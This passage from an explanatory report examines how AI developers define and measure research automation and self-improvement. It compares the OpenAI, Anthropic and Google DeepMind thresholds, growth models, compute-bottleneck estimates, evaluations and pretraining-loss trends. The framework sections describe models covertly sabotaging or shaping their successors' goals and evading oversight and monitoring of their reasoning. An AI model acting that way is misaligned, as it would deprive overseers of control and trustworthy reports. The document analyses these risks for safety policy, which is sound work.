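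The cost condition excludes a system that can do every job but is far too expensive to use. If AI researchers cost fifty times as much as people for the same work, Anthropic could afford very few of them, and its research would change little. If they cost about the same as people, the company could expand its research staff as quickly as it could obtain chips. A staff of AI systems that worked only as fast as the people it replaced would still meet the test, because this route does not require any acceleration to have happened yet.

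The other route is that AI doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, a 9-fold gain in a year at the ordinary pace becomes an 81-fold gain at double the pace. Two years of progress fit into one, and the gains multiply (9 × 9 = 81).

Version 3.0 expressed the same idea as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Readers pointed out that the wording could refer to either the overall progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities.

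Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings could give very different results. Suppose AI helps every researcher write twice as much code and set up twice as many experiments, while the supply of chips stays the same. Productivity might double by some measures, but the models might improve only 1.2 times as fast because most of the new experiments are waiting for chips. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading but would still be far below it under the reading it chose.

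The baseline has also changed. In the July version that Cotra describes, it is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. This probably makes the threshold harder to reach than a baseline of average progress would. It also means that an early spurt of human progress does not count as evidence of automation.

An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic can act on a forecast. Automation must be a plausible cause, which excludes a doubling that came only from buying several times as many chips. Anthropic does not need to prove that cause or work out exactly how much of the doubling AI produced.

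Anthropic's second route and OpenAI's lagging indicator both measure the pace of progress, but their thresholds are very different. If both companies measured the same kind of progress from the same baseline, Anthropic's doubling would shorten OpenAI's 20-week generation to 10 weeks, while OpenAI's threshold is four weeks. At five times the pace, the yearly 9-fold gain in Anthropic's example would become about 59,000-fold. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, while Anthropic can act before it has seen the doubling. Anthropic's threshold is therefore likely to apply much earlier in the same course of events.

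### Sabotage in a row of its own

A separate row of Anthropic's policy, on sabotage by models in high-stakes positions, covers the risk that a model might covertly shape its successor's goals. The relevant factors are how much people rely on the model, what it has access to, and whether it could act covertly towards a goal of its own.

A model that writes and checks training code could corrupt the next model even if it works at an ordinary human pace. Conversely, AI could double the pace of progress through thousands of small, well-checked contributions, with no single model in a position to do much damage. Version 2 of Anthropic's framework would probably have required the analysis of misaligned goals in the case of doubled progress, but might not have required it for the model working at human pace. With separate rows, Anthropic can reach a different conclusion about each case.

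Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on publication. Since version 3.0, the company has published "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out its safety goals, and "Risk Reports", which quantify the risk across its released models. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and have a say in who conducts it.

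Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt development. Anthropic states that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even when the policy does not require one. This leaves the decision with the company when it may have the most to gain from continuing, although it also allows Anthropic to stop for reasons the thresholds do not cover.

### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

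Google DeepMind calls a capability threshold a "critical capability level". Its September 2025 framework has two for machine learning R&D, each named for what it measures.

A model reaches the *acceleration* level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. This is a lagging indicator, since the faster progress must already have occurred. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't quantify "substantially". The company can therefore consider evidence that doesn't reduce to one figure, but even an outsider who knew the exact pace of its progress could not be sure whether a model had reached the level.

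A model reaches the *automation* level when it has the ability to fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. This is close to Anthropic's first route, but it considers individual research teams rather than the whole staff. The difference could matter because a company might be able to automate each team's work and still need people to decide which teams get the chips. It would then reach Google DeepMind's level while arguably falling short of Anthropic's.

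For both levels, the framework calls for tighter security and, before release, a review of the case that the risks are acceptable. The recommended security is stricter for automation than for acceleration, presumably because anyone who stole a model that can automate research could use it in place of a complete research team. In the 2025 revision, Google DeepMind extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach these levels, because a model can accelerate research without leaving the company. OpenAI covers internal agents for the same reason.

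The framework covers deceptive and self-directed behaviour in a separate part on misalignment, which Google DeepMind describes as exploratory. This part sets two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control if nobody took further precautions. At the second, it might do so even when people or other systems monitor its outputs, including its written reasoning.

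Google DeepMind has also moved away from self-replication. Its first framework, in 2024, had a separate autonomy domain for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The second version dropped that domain and introduced the levels for instrumental reasoning. The 2024 framework already had a separate domain for machine learning R&D, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave research automation a separate threshold only in later versions of their frameworks.

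### Labels and tests side by side

| Framework and label | Unit measured | Test | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement, High | The work of all OpenAI's researchers | Impact equal to a mid-career engineer for each researcher, against 2024 | High-standard security controls |
| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement, Critical (leading) | One agent | A superhuman research scientist | Halt development until safeguards for this level are specified |
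| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement, Critical (lagging) | Time between generations of models | One-fifth of the 2024 time, sustainable for several months | The same halt |
| OpenAI, Loss of control | One model | Skill, independence and ability to evade oversight | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, Automated R&D in key domains (staff) | The whole research staff | AI could replace it at competitive cost | Published risk reporting; a pause is at Anthropic's discretion |
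| Anthropic, Automated R&D in key domains (pace) | Overall AI capabilities | Twice the earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause | The same |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Models in positions of trust | Reliance, access and ability to act covertly | The same |
| Google DeepMind, Machine Learning R&D, acceleration | The pace of AI progress | Substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Tighter security and a review before release or large-scale internal use |
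| Google DeepMind, Machine Learning R&D, automation | Any AI research team at Google | AI can do all its work at comparable cost | The same review, with stricter security |
| Google DeepMind, Misalignment (exploratory) | One model | Ability to undermine human control undetected | Further precautions, such as monitoring its reasoning |

Every threshold for AI research in the table can be crossed without any model changing its own code or weights. The companies measure how much labour AI replaces or how fast research moves as a result. Even OpenAI's superhuman scientist would meet the threshold by being good at research, whatever system it works on. The parts of the frameworks that deal with a single system are mostly about deception and escape from control. Only OpenAI calls the automation of research "self-improvement", and in its legal framework it uses the same word for something much closer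 to the older idea of a model improving itself.

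## Whether improvement feeds on itself in one system, one company or the industry

If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress, and progress would then settle at the new speed. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement brought the next one sooner. Better AI can do more research, but researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more work. Economists use a short equation to weigh these two effects.

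### The growth model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured as the research work it does per unit of compute, and let *C* be the compute that runs the AI researchers. If AI does all the research, total research effort is *A × C*. Doubling the number of chips would double it, and so would software that did the same work on half the chips.

The symbol *λ* (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. At *λ* = 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast, and below 1 it brings less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The symbol *β* (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 1, software that is twice as good takes twice the work to improve by another 1 per cent. The growth rate of *A* is then

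*growth rate of A = k × (A × C)^λ × A^(−β) = k × A^(λ − β) × C^λ*

where *k* is a constant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses this model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The ratio *r = λ/β* is known as the returns to research effort.

With *C* fixed, growth speeds up as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows down if *λ* is less than *β*. If *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, raising it by about 15 per cent. If *λ* is 0.7 instead, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), cutting it by about 19 per cent.

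If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take just under 6 years in the faster case and about 30 in the slower one. In the faster case, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within eight years, so it must stop being accurate before then. But growth accelerates slowly at first, since *A* has to grow 32-fold before its growth rate doubles, so a value of *r* slightly above 1 doesn't imply a takeoff within weeks.

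In models of research, *λ* is usually at most 1. Growth can still accelerate if *β* is smaller than *λ*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2, and each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent.

More compute can also make up for weak returns. At *λ* = 0.7, doubling *C* raises the growth rate by 62 per cent, which more than offsets the 19 per cent lost when *A* doubles. AI companies have been buying more chips every year, so we can't tell from their steady progress whether software alone could sustain that pace.

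### What the model means at each scale

For a single system, *A* is its skill at improving itself. In the AIDE² run, this was the quality of the scaffold. Nearly everything else, including the language model, the chips, the test problems and the money for each round, came from outside. Ideas probably run out quickly at this scale because one program has only so many parts to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already gets 50 per cent of the possible work out of a chip, so perfecting it could only double its speed. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't improve also limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that stalls for either reason a "growth spurt".

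For a company, *A* is the stock of private methods it uses to build and run its models. A company can change the scaffold, training code, data and model design, so it has many more places to look for improvements. It still has to buy data and chips, largely with investors' money, and it needs the chips both for experiments and for running AI researchers. It also picks up ideas from rivals and universities without paying for the research.

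At the scale of the industry, *A* is the knowledge that developers share, so ideas that one company borrows from another are part of the loop. Chips are a tighter limit for the industry than for one company, because a company can outbid its rivals for chips but the industry as a whole can use only what manufacturers produce. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore distinguishes the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or helps to produce more chips. Both of these extend well beyond the AI companies.

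### Estimates of the returns

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Volunteers improve it by proposing changes and testing each one, and they record how much each accepted change adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests and estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold of 1, but the true value could still be above it.

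Epoch AI's median estimates were above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Epoch AI gives these estimates less weight than the chess result because the data are much thinner. Each combines a single average rate of progress with a count of the people publishing papers. Chess may still overstate how readily AI progress feeds on itself, since testing a change to Stockfish means playing games, which takes far less computing power than training a language model.

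Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research effort for language models. Counting papers on language processing gave a central estimate above 1, while the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing implies a value of about 0.96. The paper count omits ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of today's language models that came from work on computer vision. The company figures omit academic research. Because research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, including academic research would raise the 0.96 estimate. An estimate for one company also credits that company's effort with progress that the whole field produced.

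Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model works under such extreme conditions. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while an AI workforce might grow a thousandfold. Taken literally, the equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers, but in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

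A newer estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), does not assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli objects that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into *efficiency*, how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own rate of return, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

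From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. In the simple model above, a return of 1.07 would produce only very slow acceleration, and the growth rate would rise by about 5 per cent for each doubling of *A* when *β* = 1. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of either would make an explosion less likely.

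### Whether compute stops the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in a March 2025 report that once AI does the research, better software alone might be enough for progress to keep accelerating. Most of the dispute over this "software intelligence explosion" is about experiments, which also need compute.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* grants that an explosion in AI progress would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But it notes that AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. Better programming tools have also automated parts of research for decades without dramatic acceleration.

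If labour and compute are *complements*, more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are *substitutes*, a company can make up for scarce chips with more or better thinking, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. A standard formula for the pace of research, giving the two inputs equal weight, is

*pace = [½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *L* is the research labour and *ρ* (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is below zero, research cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present pace, even with unlimited labour. Epoch AI cites a study of American manufacturing that puts *ρ* at about −0.4. With that value, research could reach only about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added. The ceiling rises to 32 times at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1, and there is no ceiling when *ρ* is zero.

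Eth and Davidson had assumed zero in their report. Davidson now thinks that was probably a little too high, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), his reply to Epoch AI, makes several objections to borrowing numbers from factories:

- The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply the labour many thousands of times.
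- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, gave a median guess of six times.
- Over longer periods, firms find ways to use abundant labour, and the estimates move closer to zero.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company could run more of them on the same chips.

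Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low, based on conversations with researchers about what unlimited labour could do, such as running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. This is his weakest argument, since how fast research can go without more chips is the point in dispute. He concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and zero, so the bottleneck would matter only late in an explosion. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

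A commenter on Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

Even if experiments come to need less compute, a sceptic can reply that the ones that matter may be those close in size to the largest training runs, which use more compute as models grow. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because companies that were rapidly adding chips had little reason to look for methods that work without more chips. A company short of chips might look for such methods and find some. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than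 the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has therefore fallen, yet software progress has not slowed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions of the argument on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58.

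They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. In that case, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became *easier* to find as it improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

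Both results come from the same 27 observations and depend on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, following a press report about OpenAI. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, whereas Davidson believes it has fallen. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The one-third ratio could be too low without distorting the results if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort them badly.

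Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, *ρ* = 0, where there is no ceiling but extra labour still helps less when compute is fixed. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research effort by only 26 per cent, and the returns would fall to a third of the earlier estimates, which puts them all below 1. Davidson also considers *ρ* = 0 but concludes that the returns would be well above the level needed for an explosion. They may differ partly because he expects better software to let experiments use less compute, while Ho and Whitfill hold the experimental input fixed. Ho and Whitfill recommend giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be much better evidence than company accounts or factory data.

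### How much research a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues try to get around this dispute. They think nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough to say how people, AI and experiments combine. Their test instead multiplies three quantities that companies could in principle measure:

*return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

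If the product of the three quantities exceeds 1, progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs. The return to research is estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The third quantity is about 6.5 when capability is measured on Epoch AI's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

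The estimate of the actual figure relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop seems too weak to sustain itself.

That conclusion could easily change. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers are very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. The threshold is just as uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 2.5-fold a year for the basic training of large models to 10-fold for the whole process. A one-point gain would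 have to add about 18 per cent to research effort at 2.5-fold but only 7 per cent at 10-fold, which the rough estimate of 9 per cent would exceed. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input, so it is probably the most useful number companies could publish.

METR's note on the paper identifies the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The note lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but it describes none of the evidence as overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid one. The acceleration might also be narrow, because AI could become much better at finding efficient algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

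### When the loop runs through money and chips

All these estimates hold compute fixed, but a successful AI company can buy more compute. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. This economic loop can work even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, its strength adds to that of the software loop. A software loop of strength 0.7 would fade out on its own, but adding 0.4 from the economic loop would bring the total above 1, and progress would accelerate.

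Epoch AI's essay argues that the most important feedback loop will run through the whole economy. According to its estimates, research and development accounts for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The largest returns should therefore come from automating ordinary work. AI could also ease the chip shortage, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and in the industries that supply that chain.

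Loops of this kind are slower because factories, power supplies and data centres take time to build and need public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Within a single company, revenue from better models already helps pay for further improvement, since a growing company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much. Its models could improve faster every year even if *λ* is below *β*, and an outsider who saw only the pace of progress could easily mistake this for software improving itself.

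## What model tests and company records show about the pace of research

By August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were working more hours than its researchers, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models were improving faster. A model can do well in tests and still be too unreliable for real research, and agents can spend many hours on work nobody needs. A company can run twice as many experiments and learn little from the extra ones, and even a useful discovery may not be used in a training run for months. It therefore helps to distinguish what a single model can do, how much work agents do, how much research gets done, and how fast the models improve.

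### Testing a model on research tasks

The usual way to test a model's research skills is to give it a problem whose solution can be scored. Anthropic gives every model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

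The task stays the same from one model to the next, so the higher score can't come from an easier problem. But it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster, because engineers have already worked hard on the code for the large training runs, and that code probably has much less waste left. The test also doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems, because Anthropic sets the goal and decides what counts as success.

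Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It looked at real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent, a difference of about 17 decisions.

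Anthropic warns that the comparison is not like-for-like, because the company deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments. However, a Claude model acting as judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked for a total of 800 hours,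 around ten times as long as two people work in a week, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products.

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, that length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could only put the figure at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tests are expensive to make, partly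 because somebody has to find out how long each task takes a person.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's test of judgement.

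These results are more consistent than they seem, because models do extremely well when a program can check the answer and less well when somebody has to decide what is worth reporting. Epoch AI studies AI but does not build frontier models, so its tasks measure analysis and writing more than engineering.

In all of these tests, the model works on something other than itself. The tests are relevant to research automation and to OpenAI's leading indicator of a superhuman research scientist, but they don't measure whether a system gets better at changing its own code.

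### Where the developers stand against their thresholds

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, not Critical, for self-improvement. At High, a model helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal from the previous autumn by building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern fits High much better than Critical, because a person still has to define the task. OpenAI chose both the goal and the measurements that showed it had met the goal, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

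According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used three kinds of internal evidence to assess the danger from automated research: research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also judged that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

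That last criticism mattered because, by autumn, Anthropic was close to its threshold under the criterion based on the pace of progress, or past it in Cotra's view, while people were still directing the research.

METR had much better access for its October assessment than outsiders usually get. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so publishing everything might not have resolved the uncertainty.

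Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. If that is right, the company has not reached its acceleration level.

### How much work the agents do

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday measures only the agents' running time, divided into eight-hour days. A researcher who kept four agents running for six hours would use 24 agent-hours, or 3 agent-workdays. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was still less than the total hours of human labour.

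An agent-workday may produce more or less than a person's day of work. An agent may finish in minutes what would take an engineer an afternoon, or it may spend hours pursuing a mistake. Several agents may also attempt the same task so that the researcher can keep the best result. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much agents achieve, though it is good evidence that they have become part of normal research at OpenAI.

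The use is also very uneven. The heaviest tenth of users each ran up more than $7,000 a day at public prices, compared with a median of more than $600. OpenAI's High threshold depends on help for every researcher, so the median is the more relevant of the two. ("Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.)

OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning comes from counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Counting tokens probably understates the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project may take thousands of lines. An agent could have considerable influence over what a team does next without writing much about it. Still, people at OpenAI set the priorities, so the low figure seems broadly right.

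To see whether the agents succeed, OpenAI had another agent classify research sessions from January to July. It grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose in several groups, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic uses a stricter definition, counting a session as successful only if another Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A lower rate at OpenAI would not show that its agents were worse, since the two companies count different things and give their agents different work.

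Changes in the tasks could explain part of the improvement at both companies. Researchers learn what agents are good at, describe their problems more clearly and stop asking for things that never work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's sorting by length partly addresses this, but two tasks that would each take a person six hours can differ a lot in difficulty for an agent.

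### Whether researchers get more done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. This timing strongly suggests that AI was the main cause. But Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

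When code takes less effort to write, people also use it for less valuable work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no company would have put an engineer on it for that long, and Anthropic presents it as work that would otherwise not have happened, so the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of research.

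Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its staff poll. In March 2026 it asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output with no AI models, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

These answers may be unreliable because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and some have done little work without it in the past year. METR's doubts about the calibration of such answers apply here too. Even exact answers would measure what each person produces, not how soon the next model arrives.

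OpenAI tracks experiments as well as code. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's computing capacity also grew a lot over that period. More computing capacity allows more experiments with or without agents, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

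Researchers at OpenAI also seem to ask one another for technical help less often. Several teams saw attendance fall at their troubleshooting office hours in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. More chips would, if anything, have led to more requests for help. The record shows that agents have removed one source of delay, but not how much of the total delay it accounted for.

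None of these before-and-after figures has a comparison group of researchers who worked without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures on code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

### A measure of progress that starts with guessing words

Only measurements of the models can show whether they are improving faster. METR (2026) pointed out in July that this evidence always comes late, since nobody can observe a gain before a model has it. An evaluator also has to estimate how much of the gain came from human research and from extra computing before crediting the rest to AI.

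OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one such measure in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore reveal a lot about progress in AI.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and the evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so probabilities of 10, 50 and 100 per cent give penalties of 2.3, 0.69 and zero. The average penalty over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the *pretraining loss*, and a lower value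 means better prediction.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has left at each step. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The test text was OpenAI's internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, so the figures most directly measure how well the models predict code.

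METR's analysis of these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

### What else could explain the faster fall

The sevenfold figure looks more dramatic because it compares 2026 with a period when prediction barely improved. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but almost entirely through later stages of training. Prediction began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

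In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation for the bend that does not require AI to have sped up research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research to a model all at once and begin catching up on the computing power it had been unable to use. This fits the timing of the bend and implies that the loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had caught up. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the explanation will look much weaker. Pachocki's post allows that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as that year.

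The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little unseen text to test on. Its models have also changed how they divide text into tokens, and a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text with each one. If OpenAI did not correct for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the early progress would look smaller than it was and the later acceleration larger. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

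Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute. That would show whether OpenAI got better predictions from larger runs or from better methods, but not whether people or agents found those methods.

Anthropic published its own loss curve two weeks after OpenAI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures. The loss went from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Losses depend on the test text and the tokens, so the levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but the change in speed is. The loss fell by roughly 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the last, about 2.4 times as fast. That ratio may be too high, because it compares the release dates of older models with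 the internal date of an unreleased one.

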